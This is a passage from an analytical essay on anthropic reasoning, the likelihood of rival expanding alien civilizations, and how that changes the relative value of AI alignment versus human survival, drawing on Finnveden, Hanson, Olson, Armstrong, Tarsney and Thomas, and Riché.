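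The calculation covers only civilizations that exist now, but we could also lose galaxies to one that evolves two billion years from now. This makes little difference to the 85%, because most of that probability comes from cases in which life is so rare that no rival is likely to appear later either. In the same update, the median share of habitable planets on which life arises is 3 × 10⁻³⁸.

The result depends much more on how wide the uncertainty is about the rate at which life originates than on the median estimate. Raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude has only a minor effect, because the lower tail extends much further than that. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 32% before the update. Someone who thinks chemists already know enough to rule out extremely low rates would get a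 much smaller figure.

### Why our early date might mean we have rivals

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which may be surprisingly early for a civilization to appear. Hanson and colleagues start from the hard steps that life must complete to produce a civilization. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

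About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last roughly two thousand times as long. Most of these longer-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim and burn their fuel slowly. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilizations should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues find that over 99% would, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

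Their explanation is that once expanding civilizations have filled the universe, no others can evolve in an empty galaxy. Any civilization that finds itself in one must therefore have appeared early, no matter how long red dwarfs keep shining.

Hanson and colleagues' model has three unknowns. They estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of life on Earth, with six as a middle value. They estimate how often expanding civilizations arise by assuming that today is a typical date for one to start expanding, and they infer how fast these civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. On these assumptions, expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated meeting times runs from 0.49 to 2.2 billion years.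 With twelve steps and three quarters of light speed, it runs from 0.19 to 0.88 billion years.

Each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, a very small part of what it could have reached. Hanson and colleagues count about 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, a cube 3.26 billion light years on a side. At that density, the region within Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years holds about 38 billion galaxies, so each civilization gets between 0.0003% and 0.08% of them. The higher figure is still only about 0.6% of the galaxies we could reach at half the speed of light, much less than Finnveden's 5%.

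In this model, expanding civilizations eventually fill all of space, so others would take practically everything we left behind. The replaceable share, q, is therefore close to 1. Under the last section's assumptions about value, this makes the case for putting alignment ahead of survival much stronger than it is with Finnveden's figure.

The argument's first premise is its weakest. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues have since forcefully challenged the idea that evolution had to pass a series of hard steps at all. Without several such steps, when we appeared is much less surprising, and we have less need of a deadline to explain it.

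### What our existence implies under SIA

Another argument for a crowded universe doesn't need hard steps. Finnveden began with an unknown, f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilization that expands between galaxies. f is the product of three other fractions: the fraction of planets on which life begins, the fraction of those on which life becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent civilizations that send probes to other galaxies. For the first, Finnveden started with the very broad probability distribution from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and made it more pessimistic, with a median of one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets.

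The next step uses the fact that nobody has arrived. Given the history of planet formation, and assuming probes that travel at 80% of light speed, about N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets formed early enough and near enough for their civilizations to have reached us by now. The chance that none of them produced an expanding civilization is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN).

If f were 10⁻¹⁵, we would expect about 17 such civilizations, and the chance of seeing an untouched galaxy would be one in 36 million. At 10⁻¹⁶ the chance is about 18%, and at 10⁻¹⁷ it is 84%. Below that, we would expect an untouched galaxy anyway, so seeing one hardly helps us distinguish between smaller values of f.

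SIA does distinguish between them, because it weights each hypothesis by how many civilizations like ours it implies. If life and intelligence are ten times as common under one hypothesis as under another, the first gets ten times the weight. The third factor, whether civilizations go on to expand, gets no such boost, which is why SIA also makes a late filter more likely. The weighting pushes f upwards until the absence of visitors becomes hard to explain, and the two updates together leave only a narrow range for f.

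A hand calculation gives nearly the same result. If we start by giving each power of ten about equal probability over the range that matters, the updated probability density for f is proportional to e^(−fN). Its median is ln 2 / N, or 0.693 / (1.74 × 10¹⁶), which is about 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ in Finnveden's full calculation. The pessimistic starting point has almost no effect on the answer because the SIA update is so strong.

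Finnveden simulated a sphere containing about 400 billion galaxies, represented by about 100,000 points, until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. Civilizations appeared at random at the rate f implied and spread at 80% of light speed, and whichever reached a point first kept it. With f at its median, we would be first to only 0.5% of the space we could reach, and other civilizations would eventually reach nearly all of that 0.5% if we didn't.

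The 5% is an average over all values of f. It is ten times the figure for the median because we would get a far larger share at lower values of f. These emptier universes also lower the average replaceable share, q, to 64%. This average over space is the right one to use in the formula R(v − qa), but q is close to 1 in the typical case and much lower in the cases where we would get the most.

Finnveden's summary gives the replaceable share as around 70%, while the body of the post says 64%. Uncertainty in the assumptions makes a larger difference. The share is 49% if habitable planets formed early and civilizations develop quickly, and 81% if both happen late. In a later discussion, Finnveden was willing to defend a range of 30% to 95%, and named the feasibility of travel between galaxies as one of the main remaining doubts.

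Olson also applies SIA, but with a different model, and gets a similar picture. Let s(t₀) measure how many opportunities expanding civilizations have had to reach a typical place by now, and s(∞) how many they will have had by the end of time. Olson's estimates are 1,268 and 207,986, so nearly all the opportunities are still to come. If a search of the whole sky found no expanding civilizations, the expected fraction of the universe that stays untouched forever would be

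s(t₀) / (s(t₀) + s(∞)v³).

At 80% of light speed this is about 1.2%. Finnveden's figures imply that 36% of our 5%, or 1.8% of the space we could reach, would stay empty without us. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that the models cover different regions and make different assumptions.

In Olson's model, the chance under SIA that at least one expanding civilization is visible somewhere in the sky is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That is 87.5% if they expand at half the speed of light and 49% if they expand at 80% of it. If better surveys keep finding none, people who accept SIA will have to conclude that expansion is very fast, that it is hard to see, or that it doesn't happen.

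Kipping reaches a related result from the simplest assumptions. In his model, the fraction of the universe already filled is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is how often a galaxy launches a wave of probes and k depends on the waves' speed and how long they have had to spread. If civilizations like ours appear in proportion to λ, but only in the space that is still empty, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). That number peaks when kλ = 1 and 63% of the universe is full, because fewer launches would mean few civilizations of any kind and more would leave hardly any room for new ones. Kipping's model covers only the period up to the present, so it doesn't estimate how much of the universe we would end up with.

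### Why red dwarfs change the answer under SSA

The Center on Long-Term Risk report ran both SIA and SSA on a single model, starting from three sets of assumptions about how easily life arises. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1% with all three sets. Under SSA, it was 64% to 70% with the most optimistic set, 85% to 89% with the middle one and 92% to 95% with the most pessimistic. The ranges reflect different choices of which observers to count, which mattered much less than whether the report used SIA or SSA.

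The SSA result was surprising because Hanson and colleagues implicitly rely on SSA when they treat our date as typical. The report used the same reference class, all civilizations that have not yet expanded, but failed to replicate their conclusion.

The disagreement depends on whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life. SSA favours hypotheses on which a civilization like ours is typical, and two explanations would make us typical. In the first, red dwarf planets could support civilizations for trillions of years, but expanding civilizations will fill the universe first. In the second, red dwarf planets can't support advanced life, so most civilizations appear around stars like the Sun, at roughly our date, and we don't need rivals to explain why we appeared now. The second explanation is simpler, and SSA will favour it if we give it a reasonable chance to begin with.

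The effect is so strong that, in one of the report's tests, the SSA update raised the chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years from 0.3% to 55%. The chance that we are alone was still 58% after the update. Another test used starting probabilities spread evenly over a wide range and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. The chance that we are alone was then 59%, or 40% if the only evidence was that we are not inside another civilization's territory. If we were certain that long-lived red dwarf planets can support advanced life, SSA would favour the deadline and a universe with rivals.

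The report also suggests that Hanson and colleagues may have gone wrong by comparing us with two different groups of civilizations. They estimate the number of hard steps by, in effect, comparing us with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, but they argue that we are early by comparing us with civilizations on every kind of planet. If we use the wider comparison throughout, it is hard to believe in both many hard steps and very long-lived habitable planets, because if both existed, almost no civilization would find itself on a planet like ours. The apparent earliness that the deadline is supposed to explain may therefore come from combining the two comparisons.

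The kind of star we orbit is evidence too. By the estimates in the report, red dwarfs have about 50 times as many rocky planets as stars broadly similar to the Sun. If each planet were equally likely to produce observers, we would have had about a 2% chance of finding ourselves around a Sun-like star. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, agree that our location counts against red dwarfs hosting a large majority of life. But they think the two kinds of star could host comparable amounts, and that life around red dwarfs could lie mostly in the future. They also point out that we are sampling individuals, so Sun-like stars might have larger populations even if they have no more civilizations.

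Knowing whether red dwarf planets are habitable would therefore be unusually valuable. Evidence that they can support complex life would undermine the SSA case for our being alone, but it would change very little under SIA, which already implies that we have rivals.

### How the estimates compare

| Model | Treatment of our existence | Who else is there | What we would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* | Not used as evidence that life is common | 39–85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe | Everything we can reach, if we are alone |
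| Hanson and colleagues | Our date is typical (SSA) | 40–50% of the universe already taken | 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, under 0.1% of the reachable universe |
| Finnveden | SIA | About 95% of our reach taken before we arrive | 5% on average, 64% of which others would otherwise take |
| Olson | SIA | About 99% of the universe eventually taken, at 80% of light speed | No separate figure |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | SIA | Under 0.1% chance that we are alone | About 0.1% in the scenario that fits best |
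| Center on Long-Term Risk | SSA | 64–95% chance that we are alone | Nearly everything, if we are alone |
| Kipping | SIA | Most weight on a universe that is 63% full today | No figure |

Among models that predict rivals, estimates of our share differ by a factor of 50 or more. In the scenario that best fits the Center on Long-Term Risk model, about 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in a region the size of the observable universe, and each gets very little. Finnveden's 5% is therefore among the higher estimates for a crowded universe, and the stakes could be much lower than the last section's table suggested.

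Whether we have rivals at all makes a larger difference, and current astronomical evidence can't settle it. Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from our existence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that any model must be consistent with at least one civilization having arisen here. It concludes that models predicting far less than one civilization in the observable universe are less credible, and that we are probably not alone. It acknowledges that statisticians and philosophers dispute whether our existence can be used as evidence in this way.

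Brewer and colleagues think we can learn much less from it. Suppose there are N places where observers could arise, each with probability p. On their approach, our existence supports a hypothesis in proportion to

1 − (1 − p)^N,

the chance that anybody exists anywhere. This is small if p is far below 1/N, but it levels off once p is well above 1/N. So our existence rules out a universe in which nobody was likely to appear, but tells us almost nothing about whether there are ten civilizations or ten billion.

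The argument depends heavily on whether N counts civilizations in the observable universe or in the whole universe. If it counts only those in the observable universe, our existence is strong evidence against a hypothesis that predicts a millionth of a civilization there. But the whole universe may be vastly larger, in which case a civilization would exist somewhere even if life were extremely rare, and it would probably be alone in the region it could observe. We have no reason to think the universe ends at the edge of what we can see, so the case against our being alone seems weaker than *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* suggests, unless we accept the self-indication assumption (SIA).

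The usual objection to SIA is that it makes people far too confident. Brewer and colleagues give an example using a closely related rule. Someone who has spent their whole life in a cell and knows no astronomy could start out treating every order of magnitude for the frequency of life as equally likely. They would then conclude from their existence alone that life almost certainly arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Olson similarly thinks it may be a reason for suspicion that the SIA results barely depend on the cosmology, the history of planet formation or our starting beliefs. He considers SIA the weakest part of his own argument.

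SSA has its own problems. Its answer depends on whether planets trillions of years from now will be habitable, which is among the things we know least about. So neither set of figures deserves the confidence that its decimal places suggest, and it would be a mistake to treat either 5% or 100% as the established size of our share. (Finnveden prefers to read the SIA figures as measures of how much our choices matter in each kind of universe, and not as probabilities.)

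### Whether rivals are a reason to hurry

MacAskill thought competition from other expanding civilizations increases the loss from delay, but not by enough to justify hurrying. A direct calculation gives an even smaller loss than he estimated.

Suppose our frontier would meet the others after a billion years, and we leave a century late. Our radius at that point is smaller by a fraction 100/10⁹, or 10⁻⁷. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of our volume that we lose is

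1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one part in three million. The speed cancels out. A civilization that would have ended up with 30 million galaxies loses about nine.

Even this figure is slightly too high, because our late start still leaves a gap between the two frontiers after a billion years. Both sides expand into the gap at the same speed, so we get half of it back, which reduces the loss to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

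MacAskill's estimate of a millionth of the resources per year, or one part in 10,000 per century, is over 300 times the first of these figures. It is hard to see how spheres that grow at a constant speed could produce such a high rate.

Without rivals, the loss from delay is even smaller. The Center on Long-Term Risk report calculates that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light loses about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ of the volume it could reach if it leaves a century late, because the expansion of space carries some galaxies too far away to catch. Rivals a billion years away raise the loss roughly tenfold, to only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

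We might meet another civilization much sooner. In the fastest scenario that Hanson and colleagues tabulate, one civilization in a hundred meets another within six million years. If we met one that soon, delaying our expansion by a century would shrink what we could reach by one part in 20,000. We could also lose everything if another civilization arrived before we had left. But its light would reach us before its probes did, and in the Center on Long-Term Risk's best-fitting scenario, the chance that light from an expanding civilization first reaches us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

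A difference of a century is also unlikely to change who gets a head start. In the same scenario from Hanson and colleagues, the middle half of expanding civilizations start within a period of about 2.6 billion years, so we are probably millions of years ahead of or behind our nearest rival.

If misaligned AI produces nothing of value and we currently have an even chance of aligning it, raising that chance by 0.000015 percentage points would make up for the galaxies we lose at the border by delaying a century. The true threshold may be lower, because another civilization would use those galaxies.

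A long delay carries greater risks than losing volume to rivals. If a war or a pandemic had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending our civilization during that century, the expected loss would be a thousandth of our whole share, which is over 3,000 times the volume we would lose to rivals by waiting.

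## Whether to act as if we are alone or as if the universe is crowded

Estimates of the chance that we are alone run from below 0.1% to 95%, and current astronomy can't tell us which is right. People still have to choose what to work on. Acting as if they live in the more likely kind of universe goes wrong when much more depends on the choice in one kind than in the other. Most people who insure their houses, for example, don't expect a fire but buy insurance because a fire would matter so much.

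Suppose we are equally likely to be alone, with 100 units of resources at stake, or in a crowded universe, with 5 units at stake. The first possibility contributes 0.5 × 100 = 50 units to the expected stakes, and the second contributes 2.5. So about 95% of the expected stakes (50 out of 52.5) come from the case where we are alone. The crowded case would account for most of the expected stakes only if we were more than about 95% sure of it.

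With the values used earlier, alignment and survival are each worth 100 units if we are alone, while in a crowded universe alignment is worth 5 and survival 1.8. At even odds, alignment is worth 52.5 units in expectation and survival 50.9, a ratio of only 1.03. Averaging the two ratios, 1 and 2.8, would wrongly suggest that alignment matters about twice as much. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should weigh alignment against survival almost exactly as they would if they were sure we are alone.

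### When copies of us make the same choice

So far we have counted only our own civilization. If the universe is big enough, it also contains exact copies of our civilization, where the same people see the same empty sky and weigh the same arguments about it. We can't affect these copies, but they will make the same decisions we do, so an evidential decision theorist will count what happens in all of them.

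Suppose a civilization exactly like ours arises a million times in a sparse universe, with 100 units for each copy, or 100 million times in a crowded one, with 5 units for each. The choice that all the copies make affects 100 million units in the sparse universe and 500 million in the crowded one. At even odds, 83% of the expected stakes are in the crowded universe, and alignment is worth about 2.1 times as much as survival. The answer reverses in favor of acting as if the universe is crowded whenever the crowded universe has more than 20 times as many copies of us, because each copy there has a twentieth as much at stake.

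The stakes are highest if expanding civilizations are common enough to fill most of space but rare enough to take a long time to meet. If life is rare, there are few copies of us. If expanding civilizations are more common, they leave little room for copies, as in Kipping's model, and each copy gets very little space.

All this requires an enormous universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk report cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. The radius of the observable universe is about 4 × 10²⁶ metres. Space looks flat or nearly flat, which suggests it is infinite or very large, but nobody has shown that it is large enough.

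### Anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) proposed a way to make such choices without first settling whether SIA or SSA is correct. In a simple example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and has to decide how much to pay for it.

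Since the people are identical, they will all make the same decision. If the price is x, heads produces one buyer who loses x, and tails produces two buyers who each gain 1 − x. On the total view, the expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so buying is worthwhile at any price below £2/3. On the average view, the two gains after tails count as one, and the expected gain is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

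so the coupon is worth at most 50p.

SIA gives tails a probability of two thirds, and SSA gives it one half. People who hold the total view therefore bet as if SIA were true, and people who hold the average view bet as if SSA were true. Both calculations use only the coin's ordinary probability of one half. They differ in how much weight the buyers give to each other's gains.

Armstrong used the idea of a "self-confirming linking" to extend this to people who aren't identical. A self-confirming linking is a belief about how people's choices are connected that comes true if they all hold it. Take a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays. If both players believe they will make the same choice, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will make opposite choices isn't self-confirming,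 because it leads both to betray. Someone who follows anthropic decision theory accepts the self-confirming belief when dealing with anyone else who would accept it. A causal decision theorist doesn't, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

It is easy to count the copies twice. Someone who raises the probability of tails to two thirds because of SIA, and then also counts both purchases, will pay up to 80p. At that price they lose 80p after heads and gain only 40p in total after tails, an average loss of 20p per toss. Armstrong notes that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses SIA. So anyone who takes Finnveden's SIA figures as probabilities has already counted our copies, and shouldn't also multiply the stakes by the number of copies.

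### Which universes have the most at stake

The Center on Long-Term Risk report applies this reasoning to its model of expanding civilizations. It scores each possible universe by its "decision-worthiness", which on the total view is the product of three numbers:

- the probability of that universe before anyone counts copies of us
- the expected number of copies of us whose civilizations go on to expand
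- the resources that each of those civilizations would control

On the average view, the last number becomes the resources that one of those civilizations would control divided by the resources of all expanding civilizations.

The two views lead to nearly opposite advice. On the total view, we should act as if we are almost certain to have rivals, with around 40 expanding civilizations in a region the size of the one we can affect. Being alone in the observable universe gets 0.2% of the weight, whichever of the report's three sets of starting assumptions we use. On the average view, being alone gets 70% of the weight with the most optimistic assumptions about life, 89% with the middle set and 94% with the most pessimistic. This is because, if other civilizations have filled the universe with people, ours is too small a part of the population to change the average much.

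These percentages are weights for making decisions, and someone could use them while believing something quite different about what is out there. They favour emptier universes than SIA does because they account for how much each civilization gets. One scenario with especially high decision-worthiness has about 150 expanding civilizations in a region the size of the observable universe, compared with 7,000 in the scenario that best fits our observations. With 150, we would get 31% of what we could affect instead of 0.1%. The 31% share is roughly half of what we would take with no rivals, and we would most likely wait about 20 billion years to see the first rival.

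The calculation ignores copies of us whose civilizations never expand and copies in short-lived simulations, because they have so little at stake by comparison. That is reasonable only if we can affect what our civilization does once it expands. If the effects of our choices fade before then, we have no more influence in the universes where we expand than in those where we don't. The Center on Long-Term Risk report relies on the possibility that an advanced AI's values will be locked in. The case for weighting universes by size therefore depends on the same assumption as the case that alignment has cosmic stakes.

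The argument so far assumes that each civilization keeps whatever it reaches first. In a deliberately contrived model of conflict, all the civilizations within our reach may fight. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to its size, the winner gets everything it could have reached without rivals, and the losers get nothing. On average, war leaves each civilization with less than it would have had in peace, so less is at stake in crowded universes. If war is likely enough, people who hold the total view should act as if we are alone.

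Trade has the opposite effect on the average view. If we can give up some resources in return for another civilization improving the lives of its own people, our choices affect more than our own small share of the population. In one version of the model, we could trade profitably with 37% of the territory that others hold, and with 14% we could at least double the value of what we give up. Under more generous assumptions, the figures are 90% and 82%. If the returns are high enough, people who hold the average view should act as if the universe is crowded.

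Both are toy models, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely war is or how profitable trade would be. But they show that the advice depends on expectations about war and trade as well as on the choice between the total and average views. Someone on the total view who expects war and someone on the average view who expects trade could each give the advice usually associated with the other view.

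### How much others would recover without us

Riché (2025) used these results to estimate the average replaceable share, q, weighting each possible universe by how much our choices matter in it. If we count only exact copies of ourselves, the best guess is 84% and the conservative estimate is 64%. With q at 0.84 and other civilizations as good as ours, alignment would be worth about six times as much as survival, instead of 2.8 times. Riché draws conclusions from this about which AI safety work to prioritize.

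Both estimates draw on earlier work. The 64% is Finnveden's figure again. Riché got the 84% by measuring areas on charts that the Center on Long-Term Risk had published, after a first estimate by eye gave 82%. The difference is trivial compared with the other uncertainties, but the 84% is not an output of the original model. Riché also guesses that accounting for stars that burn out before other civilizations arrive would lower the 84% to about 79%.

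The claim mostly fails under causal decision theory. If we ignore our copies, Riché's upper limit for the replaceable share is about 50% with the Center's starting assumptions and 1% with Finnveden's, which imply that life is extremely rare.

However, a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA assigns crowded universes a much higher probability from the start, and so reaches nearly the same conclusion as an evidential reasoner who counts copies. The low figures therefore apply only to causal decision theorists who reject SIA.

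Evidential reasoners might also count civilizations that are merely similar to ours, since our decisions can be evidence of how their members decide even if they appeared at a different time or don't see an empty sky. If we count these civilizations, crowded universes no longer lose weight for having few civilizations that see what we see, and Riché expects the replaceable share to be higher than 84%.

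In a comment on Finnveden's post, Armstrong compares a theory on which only Earth has life, and is certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes life on Earth twice as likely. Someone who follows anthropic decision theory on the total view cares about everyone who reasons as we do, including people who evolved in different circumstances, and so gives much more weight to the second theory. SIA and anthropic decision theory therefore agree only when the civilizations that share our situation are the same ones whose decisions match ours.

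### What distant populations do to the average view

The average view seems to make the size of the future unimportant, but size does matter if there is already a large population that we can't affect.

Suppose this background population has N people with average wellbeing c, and we add n people with wellbeing w. The average rises by

n(w − c) / (N + n).

If N is much larger than n, this is very close to n(w − c)/N, so adding twice as many people does almost twice as much good. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. With a large enough background population, the average view ranks outcomes the same way as a critical-level view, which adds up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below a fixed level, in this case c, the average in the background population.

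In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) worked out how much difference this makes. In their example, we can either raise the wellbeing of the 10 billion people alive now from 1 to 1.5, or prevent a catastrophe so that 10¹⁷ future people can live at a level of 2. The average wellbeing in the background population is 0.

| Background population | Value of preventing the catastrophe, compared with helping people alive now |
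|---|---|
| None | 2 times |
| 10¹³ (a very cautious count of past mammals) | 4,000 times |
| 10²⁰ (1,000 other civilizations as large as ours would become) | 40 million times |
| Critical-level view, for comparison | 40 million times |

The real background population may well be that large. We could never reach even 1% of the universe, so if there are many other civilizations, at least 99% of them should be beyond our reach. Even without other civilizations, the background population includes the mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, which Tarsney and Thomas estimate at 6.6 × 10¹⁷ or more. That exceeds the human population in the example, but it is tiny compared with the populations that might fill other galaxies.

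A large background population gives people on the average view a reason to care how big our future is, but not necessarily a reason to act as if the universe is crowded, as people on the total view should. In Armstrong's coupon example, if 100 bystanders exist whichever way the coin lands, the most that someone on the average view should pay rises from 50p to about 66p, almost the same as on the total view. But this depends on the number of bystanders being the same in both cases. A crowded universe has far more people beyond our reach than a sparse one, so each person we add changes the average less. That is why the average view still favoured acting as if we are alone in the Center on Long-Term Risk's results.

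The average view also makes the value of our future depend on how well people in other civilizations are doing. If their average wellbeing is 3, then c is 3, and filling our galaxies with people whose wellbeing is 2 lowers the average. On this view, it would be better for a misaligned AI to fill those galaxies with machinery that feels nothing. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the view.

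Its defenders could reply that we should count only the people our actions could still affect, which would remove most of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who both follow this rule can end up working against each other. In their example, Ann can create either someone with wellbeing 0, who will die before Ben makes a choice, or someone with wellbeing −1, who will live in Ben's time. Ben can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If nobody else is alive, he chooses the one person at 6. If the person at −1 is alive, he chooses the three people at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann prefers an average of 3.5 to the average of 3 that would result from creating the person at 0, so she creates the person at −1 just to influence Ben. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

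The result on background populations also doesn't combine easily with the argument from copies. Tarsney and Thomas assume causal decision theory, under which everyone we can't causally affect belongs to the background. Under evidential decision theory, our choices are evidence about what our distant copies choose, so the people those copies would create aren't a fixed background. Tarsney and Thomas leave open how this would change the result.

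### How far to trust these weights

One commenter on Finnveden's post accepted the general approach but doubted the exact numbers, and suggested that on the total view, much or most of our expected impact could still come from universes where we hardly overlap with anyone. A rough example shows how this could happen even under SIA. If there is a 0.1% chance that we are alone with 100 units at stake, and a 99.9% chance that we live in a very crowded universe with 0.1 units at stake, each possibility contributes about 0.1 units to the expected stakes, even though the crowded universe is about a thousand times as likely.

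The published results partly support the commenter's suggestion. Finnveden found that 36% of the space we would take would otherwise stay empty, and in the highly decision-worthy scenario above, we get about half the space we would get with no rivals. So the universes that matter most on the total view contain other expanding civilizations, but they are much emptier than the universe that SIA makes most likely.

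An infinite universe is a harder case because, as Armstrong points out, SIA and SSA both break down if there are infinitely many observers. Anthropic decision theory still works if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, or if people have only a finite number of options. But the total view sets no such limit. If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, nothing we do changes either total. Evidential reasoners can't avoid this problem by looking only at the difference they make, because infinitely many copies of them would make the same difference.

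The Center on Long-Term Risk model avoids the problem by covering only a very large but finite region. The report acknowledges that some proposed solutions for an infinite universe resemble the average view, which would shift weight back towards acting as if we are alone. The total view may therefore be hardest to apply in an infinite universe, where we could be sure of having copies.

Some people will distrust this method because it can require acting on possibilities that we think are very unlikely. In the standard example, the presumptuous philosopher, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher announces that SIA has already settled the matter, and offers to bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong replies that a philosopher who holds the total view should accept those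 odds, because a trillion trillion copies would collect the winnings in the larger universe. He thinks this is no stranger than acting on any other tiny chance of an enormous gain. That may not reassure people who already find such bets hard to accept, as MacAskill did when considering whether to risk a good society for a small chance of a much larger one.

Here too, the method can have us act on an unlikely possibility. By Riché's estimate, Finnveden's starting beliefs give at most about a 1% chance that there are three or more expanding civilizations per reachable region, yet someone who holds the total view and counts copies would base nearly every decision on that possibility. Riché also argues that people who are unsure whether to accept evidential decision theory should mostly act as if it is true, because under it we are choosing for so many copies at once. By this reasoning, even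 a small probability that the theory is correct can decide what we do, though Riché concedes that the argument isn't fully rigorous.

People who refuse such bets can go back to the probabilities they had before counting copies. With Finnveden's starting beliefs, they should act as if we are alone. Using the Center on Long-Term Risk's starting beliefs, Riché puts the chance of fewer than three expanding civilizations per reachable region at about 50%. That is close to the even odds in the first example, where 95% of the stakes lie in the universe where we are alone. Acting as if we are alone is still a bet on the universe with more at stake, but it depends on a 20-fold difference in resources rather than an unlimited number of copies.

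## How much good other civilizations would do with the same resources

If other civilizations would take most of what we leave behind, what they would do with it matters a great deal. Most of the figures so far assume that they would do as much good with each galaxy as we would. In MacAskill's example, where 99% of our resources are replaceable, that assumption makes aligning AI worth a hundred times as much as survival. If other civilizations would do only half as much good, the ratio falls to about 2.

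Survival is worth v − qa per unit of resources, where v is the value we would get from each unit, a is the value others would get, and q is the replaceable share. If nobody else would use the resources, survival would be worth v, so other civilizations multiply its value by 1 − qa/v. Finnveden worked through four possibilities with q at 0.64. The table also includes q at 0.84, from Riché, and at 0.99, from MacAskill's example.

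| What others would do with a galaxy | q = 0.64 | q = 0.84 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much good as we would (a = v) | 36% | 16% | 1% |
| Half as much good (a = v/2) | 68% | 58% | 51% |
| Nothing of value (a = 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As much harm as we would do good (a = −v) | 164% | 184% | 199% |

If other civilizations would do half as much good as we would with the same resources, our survival keeps at least half its value, even if they would replace us almost completely. However many of them there are, our survival is nearly worthless only if they would use the galaxies about as well as we would. They might also use them much better, in which case our survival could do harm on balance by keeping galaxies from them. With q at 0.64, this happens if they would do more than 1.56 times as much good as we would (a > 1.56v).

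### Reasons to expect others to do about as well

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) defines the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" as the claim that our civilization and others would produce similar expected value per unit of resources. The simplest argument for it is that we know of only one technological civilization, our own, and have no obvious reason to think it special. Suppose we knew only that some civilization was going to settle a million galaxies, and then learned that it was ours. We should expect a better outcome only if we knew of something unusual about humans and could tell how it would affect the use of those galaxies over billions of years. We know very little about either.

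What we know about humans points both ways. In a 2021 critique quoted at length in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have gradually extended moral concern from their own tribe to other humans and, to some extent, to animals. But we have committed genocides and built factory farms, and we are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. DiGiovanni doubts that any argument on this question is robust. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, wrote in 2015 that a species like bonobos might be more compassionate than we are, while one like chimpanzees or killer whales might be much less so. He leaned towards thinking that our replacements would be less compassionate.

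A more ambitious argument is that only certain kinds of beings ever settle galaxies. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes a series of contests that determine which ones do. Life based on carbon and water probably arises sooner and more often than any alternative, so it takes most of the space. One intelligent species comes to dominate its planet, the societies best at science and trade outcompete the rest, and a small group within them shapes the first superintelligent AI. On Earth that group might be ten people or ten thousand. If the same contests happen elsewhere, the winners should have more in common than randomly chosen aliens would.

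But these contests select mainly for ability. Two founders of AI companies could be equally clever, ambitious and good at working with others, and still want very different things for the next billion years. In that post, Riché argued only for similarity and left the counterarguments for later.

Evolution may also favour cooperation. Natural selection can reward animals for helping relatives, returning favours or earning a good reputation, and there is no obvious reason it would do so only on Earth. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) adds an economic reason, which it extends to advanced AIs. If extra resources bring you less and less benefit, you may do better to trade them away or give them to someone who will return the favour. For example, if the benefit is the square root of the number of galaxies, a civilization with 100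 galaxies gains only 0.05 from one more, while a civilization with one galaxy gains 0.41. Both could gain if the larger one sold a galaxy to the smaller.

Beings can cooperate without caring about each other. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to colonize space would first have had to learn to get along. Tomasik replied that such a species might instead keep order through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty to an in-group that doesn't extend to outsiders. A civilization could also be a reliable trading partner and still fill its own galaxies with misery, or with things that no one would value.

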